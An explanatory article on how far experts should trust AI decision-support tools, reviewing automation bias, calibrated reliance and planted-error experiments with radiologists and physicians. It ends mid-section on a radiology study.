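# How much should experts trust AI decision-support systems?

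## What it means to trust a decision-support system the right amount

A decision-support system is software that gives an expert a prediction, a recommendation or a critique while the expert makes the decision. Hospitals use such systems to flag patients who may be getting worse, and courts use them to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. Because the expert decides, such a system helps only if the expert follows its good advice and rejects its bad advice. Psychologists and engineers have worked on this problem since the 1980s, when the advice came from autopilots and control-room computers.

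A few years ago, Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was working in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that calls for early treatment. Following protocol, the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids. But Hart had seen a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys could not clear enough fluid, so the extra fluid could have ended up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the order because of the alert, and Hart refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, which raised the woman's blood pressure without adding fluid.

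Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reported the episode in 2026 and treats it as an argument for nurses being willing to override, or decide against, the system's recommendation. It probably is one, though nobody knows what the fluids would have done. But a nurse who habitually dismisses sepsis alerts will eventually dismiss a true one.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

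Trust here means the willingness to rely on a system when something is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. Reliance means following the system's advice, whatever the user feels about it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later work still builds on, explains why the two can differ. A user's beliefs about a machine shape their attitude towards it, and that attitude shapes what they intend to do, but they can act on the intention only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on.

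A nurse can distrust an alert completely and still act on it because hospital rules require it. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, was sure that a sepsis alert for one of her patients was wrong, because the algorithm was not taking the patient's leukaemia into account. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, she had to follow the sepsis protocol anyway unless a physician approved an override.

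Trust is only weakly linked to behaviour, even where no rule constrains what people do. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had correlated the two across people and found that the average correlation was quite low. In an older experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation unexpectedly caught more of its failures (53.4 percent) than low scorers did (18.7 percent). Trust also seems to change more easily than behaviour, though the evidence for this is a single experiment. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, looked at six studies, and in the only one that deliberately exposed people to AI errors, reliance fell less than trust ratings did. A hospital that surveys its staff and finds that they trust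 a new tool therefore learns rather little about what they will do when the tool is wrong.

### Misuse, disuse and two ways of matching trust to a system

In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley named the two basic failures misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that people stop monitoring it or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See's examples of misuse include the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to step in after the navigation system malfunctioned and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is a group of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. For advice on single cases, researchers now use the terms over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). A common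 explanation for over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves, even against other evidence.

Parasuraman and Riley blamed disuse largely on false alarms, and blamed many of the false alarms on designers who had ignored how rare the condition was. The arithmetic is unkind. Suppose 10 patients in 1,000 have a condition, and an alarm catches 9 of them while also going off for one in ten of the healthy. It will sound 108 times, and 99 of those alarms will be false. Staff who learn to ignore it are responding to what they have seen. (Parasuraman and Riley had a third term, abuse, for managers and designers who automate a task without regard for what this does to the people left working with it. They thought abuse encouraged both of the other failures.)

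Lee and See divide appropriate trust into several parts, two of which matter most for decision support. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Resolution is how finely that trust varies as the system's capability varies. A radiologist who believes a program is right 85 percent of the time has good calibration on average if that figure is correct. But if the radiologist has the same 85 percent confidence in every output, whether the scan is clear or blurred, that trust has no resolution. Calibrated trust in the full sense needs both, so that it matches the system's reliability, ideally case by case. A system's average reliability is much easier to learn than how its reliability differs between cases.

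### A hundred cases

Suppose a system and an expert separately answer the same yes-or-no question about 100 patients.

| | Expert right | Expert wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right | 65 | 20 | 85 |
| System wrong | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

An expert who always follows the system gets 85 of 100 cases right, compared with 75 for one who never follows it. An expert who could tell which was right whenever the two disagreed would get 95. That expert would still miss the other 5 because, with only two possible answers, the expert and the system give the same wrong answer, and no disagreement prompts the expert to check again.

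All the action is in the 30 disagreements. Start from 85, the score for always following, and let the expert override the system *k* times, being right in a share *p* of those overrides. Each correct override gains a case and each mistaken one loses a case, so the score is

85 + *kp* − *k*(1 − *p*) = 85 + *k*(2*p* − 1).

Overriding helps only when *p* is above one half. An expert who overrides the system 12 times and is right in 8 of them scores 85 + 8 − 4 = 89, which is better than either could do alone. The expert is right on 75 of the 100 patients, but on only 10 of the 30 where the two disagree. If the expert picked the 12 overrides blindly from those 30, only a third would be right, and the score would fall to 81.

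An expert can rely on the system the right amount on average and still rely on it in the wrong cases. Suppose an expert learns that the system is right in two out of three disagreements, and so sides with it in exactly 20 of the 30. That is the right number, but if the expert picks the cases at random, the expected score is about 82, which is lower than if the expert had followed the system every time.

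So an expert who overrides the system needs a reason based on something the system doesn't know. Ziad Obermeyer, a health-policy researcher at Berkeley, told Scientific American that doctors and nurses will always have information that a model lacks, such as how a patient walks or answers questions. Hart objected because of what he saw when he examined the woman. A general feeling that machines miss things would not have been enough, because an expert could feel that just as easily in the 20 disagreements where the machine is right.

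Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turned this into a method for analysing experiments. They measure reliance only where the person and the AI disagree, and they split the shortfall from the best attainable score into two losses. In the example, an expert with 12 overrides could at best have got 10 right and 2 wrong, for a score of 93. Of the 6 points between 89 and 95, then, 2 come from overriding too often and 4 from overriding in the wrong cases. (Their benchmark is someone who makes perfect use of the available information, which in practice is less than always knowing who is right, so 95 is generous.)

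The researchers who ran an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help suspected over-reliance. A reanalysis found that participants did follow the AI somewhat too often, but that nearly all of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so consistently better than the participants that the cell holding 10 cases in the table above was close to empty. Even a person who always knew when to follow the AI and when to overrule it would barely have beaten the AI alone.

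Their method also resolves an apparent contradiction. Suppose an expert overrides the system 4 times and is right once, for a score of 83. The system alone scores 85, so the expert seems to have relied on it too little. But 14 of the expert's 17 final errors come from accepting wrong advice and only 3 from rejecting right advice, which looks like over-reliance. Both descriptions are accurate, but they leave out the underlying problem, which is that the expert cannot tell right advice from wrong.

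The final score also doesn't show what an expert did. Four overrides, all correct, would give the same 89. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) makes the general point that a team can become more accurate because users take good advice more often or because they get better at telling good advice from bad, and the accuracy figure doesn't show which happened.

### When one kind of error costs more

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which is rarely true in medicine. Let *M* be the harm from a miss (saying no when the condition is there) and *F* the harm from a false alarm. An expert who overrides a "yes" removes a false alarm if right and creates a miss if wrong, so overriding is worthwhile when *pF* is larger than (1 − *p*)*M*, which means *p* is above *M*/(*M* + *F*). If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the expert should be more than 90 percent sure before overriding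 a "yes". The threshold for overriding a "no" is *F*/(*M* + *F*), or 10 percent.

The expert who was right in 8 of 12 overrides can therefore do harm while raising the score. If all 12 overrode a "yes", the 8 correct ones prevented 8 units of harm and the 4 mistaken ones added 36. The same two-in-three accuracy would have been far more than enough to justify overriding a "no".

Even with the noisy alarm described earlier, where only one alert in twelve was true, checking every alert is therefore still the right policy if a miss is more than eleven times as bad as a false alarm. How bad each error is can differ from patient to patient. For the woman on dialysis, the treatment itself was dangerous, so acting on a false alarm would have put her at serious risk, and Hart needed less certainty to refuse than he would have with most patients.

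### What studies of "appropriate trust" measure

Many studies in this area never define appropriate trust. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) reviewed work from 2012 to June 2022 in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*. Of the articles they sought out in full, 312, or 75.3 percent, gave no definition of appropriate trust or of any related concept. The definitions they found disagree. One equates appropriate trust with the accuracy of the final decision, so the expert in the example would score 89 percent. Another requires the system's perceived performance to match its actual performance, and a user who knows the figure of 85 percent and never overrides the system would meet that definition.

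Counts of over-reliance also depend on the definition. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. About half of them used a scheme that treats every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. Under that scheme, the expert who scored 89 over-relied 7 times. In 2 of those cases the expert gave up a correct answer, and in the other 5 the expert agreed with the system when both were wrong. A newer scheme, used about as often, leaves out those 5 because the advice changed nothing. The newer scheme seems better for measuring how advice affects the expert, but with both in use, two papers can report very different rates for identical behaviour. A larger worry is that 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, so their findings may not apply to experts.

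Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to the whole approach of matching trust to reliability. Judging whether the two match requires knowing which outputs were correct. They imagine a hiker who asks a tool for the shorter of two paths, gets the right answer, and is injured in a storm because the shorter path has no shelter. The hiker was right to trust the tool on path length but had asked it the wrong question. They accept that calibration is useful where the options and outcomes are well defined. A tumour that a biopsy later confirms fits that description. Hart's patient fits it less well, because the argument at her bedside was about what to do for a woman with failing kidneys, and deciding whether she had sepsis settled only part of that.

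### Three positions

One position is that designers should aim for high trust. If the system is more accurate than the expert, the expert is usually wrong when they disagree, and each blind override in the example adds a third of an error on average. An earlier Scientific American article linked one sepsis-detection algorithm to nearly 20 percent fewer deaths, a benefit that depends on staff acting on its alerts. Companies have tended to favor this position. Mehrotra and colleagues found that most company guidelines aimed to build users' trust, and that only Google's gave key considerations for calibrating it.

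Others, including Fike and colleagues, argue for calibrated trust. The best reason is that high trust yields a score of at most 85, and scoring between 85 and 95 requires an expert who overrides the system selectively and is right more often than not. The weakness of this position is that it requires experts to know, case by case, when a system is failing, and in some jobs there may be nobody who can.

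The last position is that users should trust such systems less than they are inclined to. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (Peters and Visser, 2023) argues that making people more willing to rely on a system corrects disuse, but a user about to accept a wrong answer needs to be able to find reasons against it, which greater willingness does not provide. It recommends a healthy amount of distrust alongside trust, as a separate attitude rather than a replacement. A blunter version is deliberate distrust, a design or instruction meant to make users more sceptical than they would otherwise be. Whether that helps depends on which overrides it adds. If a warning only makes experts disagree with the system more often, it raises *k*, and if all errors are equally serious, the extra overrides help only when more than half of them are right.

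## Doctors given wrong advice on purpose

To measure how often doctors override bad advice, researchers need to know which advice is bad, and the easiest way is to write it themselves. In a planted-error experiment, they mix wrong recommendations with right ones, don't tell the participants which are which, and compare how well the participants do with each.

The method's best-known result comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions presented as the output of an AI system. For each mammogram, the radiologist chose a BI-RADS category, a standard grade that helps doctors decide on the next steps in care. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

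| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In the Radiological Society of North America's 2023 press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, Dratsch said it was surprising that the system's errors affected even highly experienced radiologists.

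The inexperienced radiologists did override the system, but mostly when its suggestions were right, so over-reliance alone doesn't seem to explain the results. At these rates, an inexperienced radiologist would get about 25 of the last 40 mammograms right, while someone who copied every suggestion would get 28. The inexperienced radiologist would reject about six right suggestions and correct two or three wrong ones. A very experienced radiologist would reject about five right suggestions and correct five or six wrong ones, and so would do about as well as someone who copied.

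The experiment also had no readings without a suggestion, so we can't tell how much of the 60-point gap for beginners came from right suggestions helping and how much from wrong ones doing harm. An experiment on choosing antidepressants, *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, included cases with no recommendation. Clinicians chose correctly 35.7 percent of the time in those cases, 29.9 percent with a wrong recommendation and 38.4 percent with a right one. Harm from wrong advice made up about two-thirds of the gap between right and wrong advice, and the gain from right advice was too small to distinguish from chance.

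### Errors planted in a chatbot's answers

In one case, a 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, and weakness that got worse as the day went on. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts the signals between nerves and muscles. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis instead, and cited an electromyogram (a test of the muscles' electrical activity) that the doctors reading the case had never received.

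The physician Azra Bihorac describes this written case in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (2026). It comes from a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, later published in NEJM AI. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT, along with their usual reference sources, but they didn't have to.

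Half the physicians had access to the model's unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. Under the trial's registration, which MedPath reproduces, the errors had to be subtle, clinically significant and identifiable by trained doctors. Three physicians then scored each answer without knowing which group it came from, giving credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

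The group with sound advice averaged 84.9 percent, and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95 percent confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). For the single most likely diagnosis, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

The effect of seeing a planted error was probably larger than that. The averages appear to cover all six cases, including three where both groups had the same sound advice. If so, the loss on the flawed cases would be closer to 28 points. And only about 70 percent of the participants in each group consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician.

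Every doctor in the trial took the course, so, as Bihorac points out, the trial can't show whether the training helped, or by how much. Untrained doctors might have lost 14 points or 30. The trial does show that a course of this kind doesn't make doctors immune to wrong advice.

### When the patients' outcomes contradict the advice

Doctors in that trial who doubted the chatbot could consult a reference book, but could not wait to see how the patient fared. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave doctors feedback on patients' outcomes that contradicted an AI's advice. They recruited doctors on Prolific, an online survey platform, and asked them to imagine treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The doctor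 decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient had healed.

The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70 percent of treated patients and 20 percent of untreated patients healed, whatever their label. The difference, 50, was the drug's true effectiveness for both groups on the researchers' scale from 0 to 100. The doctors treated 89 percent of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56 percent of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second.

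The doctors' own choices helped hide the error. On average, they treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others. At the programmed rates, that means about 19 recoveries in the first group and 14 in the second, so a doctor who only counted recoveries would have concluded that the AI was right. To spot the mistake, a doctor had to compare only the treated patients in each group, who recovered equally often.

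In the second experiment, 118 doctors no longer had that excuse. The drug did nothing, and 70 percent of patients in each group, about 21 of 30, recovered with or without it. The doctors still treated 78 percent of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37 percent of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct answer was zero for both.

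In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues also asked the doctors how reliable the AI had seemed and what they thought of AI in general. Neither answer predicted how strongly they followed the labels, which fits the weak link between trust and reliance that Patton and Wickens found.

All 223 doctors were working with an invented disease and drug, and nobody told them whether the classifier had been validated. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to it could have been reasonable under those conditions. That defence is stronger for the treatment decisions than for the final ratings, because doctors were asked what the drug did only after each had seen 60 outcomes.

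### Errors the system made by itself

Planting errors lets researchers control how often and how badly the system fails, but real systems fail in their own ways. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) instead used a working program's own mistakes. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the program's estimate on screen. They had a 10-second countdown for half of the images in each round. The program was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

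The advice reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But for direct DNA sequencing, at least 25 percent of the cells should be tumour cells, and the advice sometimes moved experts to the wrong side of that threshold. In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, the expert's estimate was on the same side as the program's after being on the opposite side two weeks earlier. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and overturned a correct judgement in 38. Rosbach and colleagues count those 38 cases as automation bias, a rate of 7 percent, which is within the 6 to 11 percent that an earlier review found in other medical specialties.

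The 7 percent is a share of all 560 assessments, including the many where the program was right and could not have misled anyone, so the risk from any one wrong estimate was higher. But some of the 38 would presumably have crossed the threshold without the AI, because people who judge percentages by eye give somewhat different answers two weeks apart. The experiment had no group that repeated the task unaided, so it could not measure how many.

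Time pressure did not change the number of overturned judgements, which was 19 of 280 both with and without the countdown. The errors in those cases were larger under the countdown, averaging 27.8 points against 19.4. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that hurried experts rely on the program more. Across all the images, average reliance did rise under the countdown, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. The explanation is plausible, but with 19 widely scattered cases on each side, the difference in the size of the errors could easily be chance.

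Clinicians using a more accurate program corrected many more errors than they introduced. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), they made 1,300 assessments of ear images, first alone and then with AI support. With support, they corrected 384 of their initial errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the clinician's first diagnosis had matched the AI's, so wrong advice can't explain the change. The AI's advice could therefore have spoiled at most 13 correct diagnoses.

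### Would a colleague's wrong advice do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to calling such results automation bias. They argue that bad information makes anyone less accurate, and that wrong advice from a colleague would also lower doctors' accuracy.

This seems to be a valid criticism of the chatbot trial. Qazi and colleagues compared flawed AI advice with sound AI advice. Both groups got their advice from a machine, so the comparison can't show whether the source mattered.

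A control group could separate the two explanations. Give one group of doctors wrong advice labelled as coming from an AI, give another the same words labelled as a specialist's opinion, and give a third no advice. Call their accuracy *A*, *C* and *N*. The total harm from the wrong AI advice is *N* − *A*, which splits into two parts:

*N* − *A* = (*N* − *C*) + (*C* − *A*).

The first part is the harm that bad information from a person does, and only the second can be automation bias. The experiment would also need to give doctors correct advice under both labels. Doctors who give a machine's advice more weight than a colleague's will be misled more when the machine is wrong and helped more when it is right, so the extra weight may be justified if the machine is usually right.

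Gaube, Suresh and colleagues had already run most of this experiment in *Do as AI say* (2021). They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant received accurate advice on six cases and inaccurate advice on two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half the participants read that it came from an AI and half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

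Wrong advice made both kinds of physician much less accurate. The radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but the label made no significant difference to either group's accuracy. Twenty-eight percent of the radiologists rejected all the inaccurate advice they received, while another 28 percent gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was inaccurate.

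Later results mostly agree. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), a news report, describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they believed the source was an AI or a human specialist. The exception is a 2023 follow-up to Gaube's experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, in which physicians were more accurate when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI. All the advice in the follow-up was correct, so it can't show whether they would also have followed wrong AI advice more readily. On balance, the evidence favours Zwaan and colleagues' view that doctors are vulnerable to wrong advice and seem to be little more so when it comes from an AI.

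Some of the apparent vulnerability to wrong advice comes from doctors and AI systems making the same mistake independently, because the same misleading symptoms fool both. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested for this by showing physicians the AI's suggestions in some consultations and generating but hiding them in others. The hidden suggestions provided a baseline, without which every match would have looked like over-reliance. When physicians could see a wrong suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations, or 57 percent. When they couldn't, it still matched in 19 of 47, or 40 percent. The difference was not statistically significant.

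For the patient it makes no difference whether the doctor would have believed a colleague too. It matters more for the choice of remedy. If doctors overrate machines in particular, reminding them that machines make mistakes might help. If they have trouble recognising bad advice from any source, they need some way of checking it. (Qazi's group has since tested warning signals with 72 physicians, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.)

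A system can also do more damage than a colleague who is equally persuasive and equally often wrong, because it can advise on every case. Gaube and colleagues note that doctors typically ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves. A system may show them its answer first. Experiments that change only whether advice is labelled as coming from an AI or a person don't test either difference.

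### Written cases and high error rates

Most of these experiments took away the doctors' best reason for overriding a system, which is having information the system didn't use. Adam Hart, for example, refused to give fluids because he had seen a catheter that the sepsis alert didn't account for. In a written case, the doctor and the AI usually have the same few paragraphs, and there is no patient to examine.

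People who have other information can do better. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines how staff at a child-welfare hotline acted when a technical fault caused their software to show wrong risk scores. They still referred about 30 percent of the cases with the lowest displayed scores for further action. Overall, their decisions matched the scores the software should have shown more closely than the ones it displayed. The staff were not doctors, but the errors were real and occurred during their normal work.

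The experiments are also small. The 45.5 percent figure for very experienced radiologists comes from five people, and the chatbot trial used 44 physicians from one country and six cases. Both effects are too large to dismiss as noise, but their size could be quite different in other settings.

Then there is the error rate. Suggestions were wrong in 30 percent of the later mammograms, in a quarter of Gaube's cases, and in half the cases for the group with flawed chatbot advice. Many systems in use are far more accurate than that, and GPT-4o is now several generations old. (Not every system is so accurate. The primary-care copilot was wrong in 36 percent of the consultations where physicians could see it, with nobody planting anything.)

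A planted-error experiment measures the damage when the advice is wrong. Whether the advice does harm overall also depends on how often it is wrong and how much it helps when it is right. If right advice adds *g* points of accuracy and wrong advice costs *h*, then advice that is wrong in a share *e* of cases changes average accuracy by

(1 − *e*)*g* − *eh*,

which is positive when *e* is below *g*/(*g* + *h*). In the antidepressant experiment *g* was 2.7 and *h* was 5.8, so the advice would have helped on average as long as fewer than about 32 percent of the recommendations were wrong. The true gain might have been zero, in which case no error rate would have been low enough, so the figure is only an illustration. But it does show how the same doctors could lose accuracy with a system that is wrong half the time and gain it with one that is wrong 5 percent of the time.

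### Why rare errors may be harder to catch

*g* and *h* may change as errors become rarer, because people are worse at finding things they seldom find. A lower error rate may therefore not just mean fewer of the same accidents.

The best evidence that people miss more targets when targets are rare comes from breast cancer screening. North American screening finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, while in a typical laboratory search task the target is present half the time. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 images in a session where half had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher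 percentage of the cancers during normal work. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes the same pattern among people labelling images, who missed over half the targets in one version of the task where a tenth of the images contained a target.

A doctor checking a good system is in a similar position, except that the rare target is the system's mistake. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on measuring how prone people are to stop monitoring a machine, cites an experiment in which people caught more of an automated system's failures when it failed more often. Even then, they caught fewer than when they did the task by hand. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once and their shift is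 nearly over. None of this evidence comes from doctors checking current AI systems, so we can only guess how far their vigilance drops.

When AI errors are rare, most of an expert's objections can be wrong even if the expert stays just as vigilant. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study from outside medicine, experts checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44 percent of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct assessments. About a quarter of the assessments they checked contained planted errors, so nearly 60 percent of their objections were justified. If they checked 1,000 assessments from a system that was wrong 1 percent of the time, and their rates stayed the same, they would catch about 4 of the 10 errors and object to 99 correct assessments. Only about 4 percent of their objections would be justified, and if all errors were equally harmful, they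 would do better to accept every assessment.

More reliable systems can still be much safer. At the rates in the mammography experiment, if 30 percent of an AI's suggestions were wrong, very experienced radiologists would give about 164 wrong grades per 1,000 mammograms by failing to correct them. If only 2 percent were wrong, they would give 20, even if they caught none of the errors.

Testing this directly would take a long time. At an error rate of 2 percent, each of Dratsch's radiologists would have had to read 600 mammograms to see 12 wrong suggestions, which is one reason experimenters plant so many. Evans and colleagues' method of mixing old cases into ordinary work over months would come closer to real conditions. Wrong suggestions on those cases would put no patient at risk, because the hospital already knows the right answers.

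## Radiologists who gave accurate predictions too little weight

Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists deliberately wrong suggestions, and most of the radiologists failed to correct them. A larger experiment used a working program's actual predictions, including its mistakes. The program was more accurate than most of the radiologists who used it, but on average it did not improve their performance.

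Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists for *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a paper first released in 2023 and revised in August 2026. Most of the radiologists came through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford's health system under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

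The predictions came from CheXpert, an academic program trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gives a probability for each finding on a list and is not given the patient's history. The radiologists also gave probabilities, using a slider, and said whether they would treat or follow up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity, where something other than air seems to fill part of the lung, and abnormalities of the heart and the tissue around it.

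Of the 227 radiologists, 159 saw each patient only once. Another 33, at a Vietnamese hospital group, read the same 60 patients' X-rays under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The other 35 read 50 patients' X-rays without the AI and then again with it. The last two groups, 68 radiologists in all, allow a comparison of how the same person read the same X-ray with and without the AI.

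No definitive test exists for most of these findings, so five chest specialists at Mount Sinai supplied the reference answers. A finding counted as present if the average of their probabilities was above 50 percent. Accuracy meant how reliably a reader gave higher probabilities to patients who had the finding than to patients who didn't. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying its predictions.

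### What the predictions changed

With only the X-ray, the radiologists' probabilities were on average 22.6 points away from the reference answer, which was either 0 or 100. Adding the AI's predictions increased the error by 0.3 points, which is too little to distinguish from zero. Adding the clinical history reduced the error by 0.9 points, so the radiologists could use extra information when it came in a familiar form.

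The radiologists did take the AI into account. Their probabilities started an average of 21 points from its predictions and moved about 4 points closer. In a survey at the end, only 16 percent called the AI inaccurate and 13 percent thought it unlikely to help in practice. They also seem to have been trying, since they were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays at Stanford.

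The average effect was roughly zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. The AI also improved the accuracy of radiologists who had been unsure on their own, but reduced it for those who had been confident that nothing was there.

Someone who combines evidence correctly won't do worse on average when given more of it, because they can give useless evidence no weight. Given the losses, the radiologists must have been combining the AI's predictions with their own readings incorrectly.

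### Too little weight, and the same evidence counted twice

Agarwal and colleagues describe two possible mistakes. One is automation neglect, giving automated advice less weight than its accuracy justifies. The other is treating the AI's reading and one's own as independent evidence when both come from the same X-ray.

Odds make the second mistake easy to see. Suppose one patient in five has a disease, so the odds are 1:4. A radiologist notices a sign that is four times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. That multiplies the odds by four, to 1:1, or 50 percent. If the AI has detected only the same sign, its prediction adds no information, and the radiologist should stay at 50 percent. A radiologist who treats the prediction as a second, independent sign multiplies the odds by four again, to 4:1, or 80 percent.

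The model that Agarwal and colleagues fitted allows for both mistakes. In slightly simplified notation, it is

log [*p*(1 | *A*, *H*) / *p*(0 | *A*, *H*)] = *b* · log [*π*(*A* | 1, *K*) / *π*(*A* | 0, *K*)] + *d* · log [*π*(1 | *H*) / *π*(0 | *H*)].

Here 1 means that the finding is present and 0 that it is absent. *A* is the AI's prediction, and *H* is everything the radiologist knows without it. The letter *p* stands for the radiologist's estimate of a probability, and *π* for the correct probability. The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the logarithm of the radiologist's final odds. The middle term measures how strongly the AI's prediction points towards the finding, and *b* is its weight. The last term contains the odds based on the radiologist's own information, and *d* is the weight on those odds.

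*K* is whatever the radiologist takes into account when judging how much the AI's prediction adds. A radiologist who reasons correctly sets *K* equal to *H* and has *b* = *d* = 1. They ask how surprising the prediction is given what they have already seen. A radiologist who ignores the overlap leaves *K* empty. Automation neglect means that *b* is smaller than *d*, and the paper calls the reverse automation bias.

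Automation neglect on its own makes good advice less useful, but not harmful. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 50 percent, and the AI's prediction adds new evidence that favors disease by 9:1. The correct estimate is then 90 percent. With *b* at one half and *d* at 1, the radiologist counts the evidence as only 3:1 (the square root of 9) and reaches 75 percent. If treatment is worthwhile above 70 percent, the radiologist now treats, correctly. If the threshold is 80 percent, the radiologist wrongly decides not to treat, but would have made the same mistake without the AI. An underweighted prediction moves the radiologist's estimate in the right direction and never too far, so if it changes the decision, the new decision is better.

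Double counting has no such guarantee. In the example with the shared sign, the correct probability is 50 percent, so a radiologist with a treatment threshold of 70 percent would be right not to treat. If the radiologist sees the AI's prediction and counts the sign twice, they estimate 80 percent and treat. The AI's advice has then changed a right decision into a wrong one, even though the AI made no error.

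Ignoring the overlap can even push belief in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist gives a finding a 50 percent probability and the AI gives it 30 percent. Only about 15 percent of the cases had the finding, so a radiologist who treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence would multiply the odds by about 2.4 and go up to 71 percent. But the AI's prediction is based on the same X-ray, so the fact that it is lower than the radiologist's may well be a reason to go down. The radiologists made this kind of mistake when the AI's prediction was between 20 and 60 percent. On average, they gave higher probabilities than they did without it, while correct reasoning would have lowered them.

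### How well the model fits

The version that fitted best had both mistakes, with *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88. With those weights, the radiologist in the shared-sign example would end at 59 percent instead of 80, because giving the AI little weight also limits the damage from counting its evidence twice. (The guarantee about automation neglect strictly requires *d* to be exactly 1. At 0.88, the AI's presence also makes radiologists discount their own evidence a little, which can occasionally do harm.)

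A further test sorted the readings by what ignoring the overlap would do to the AI's evidence.

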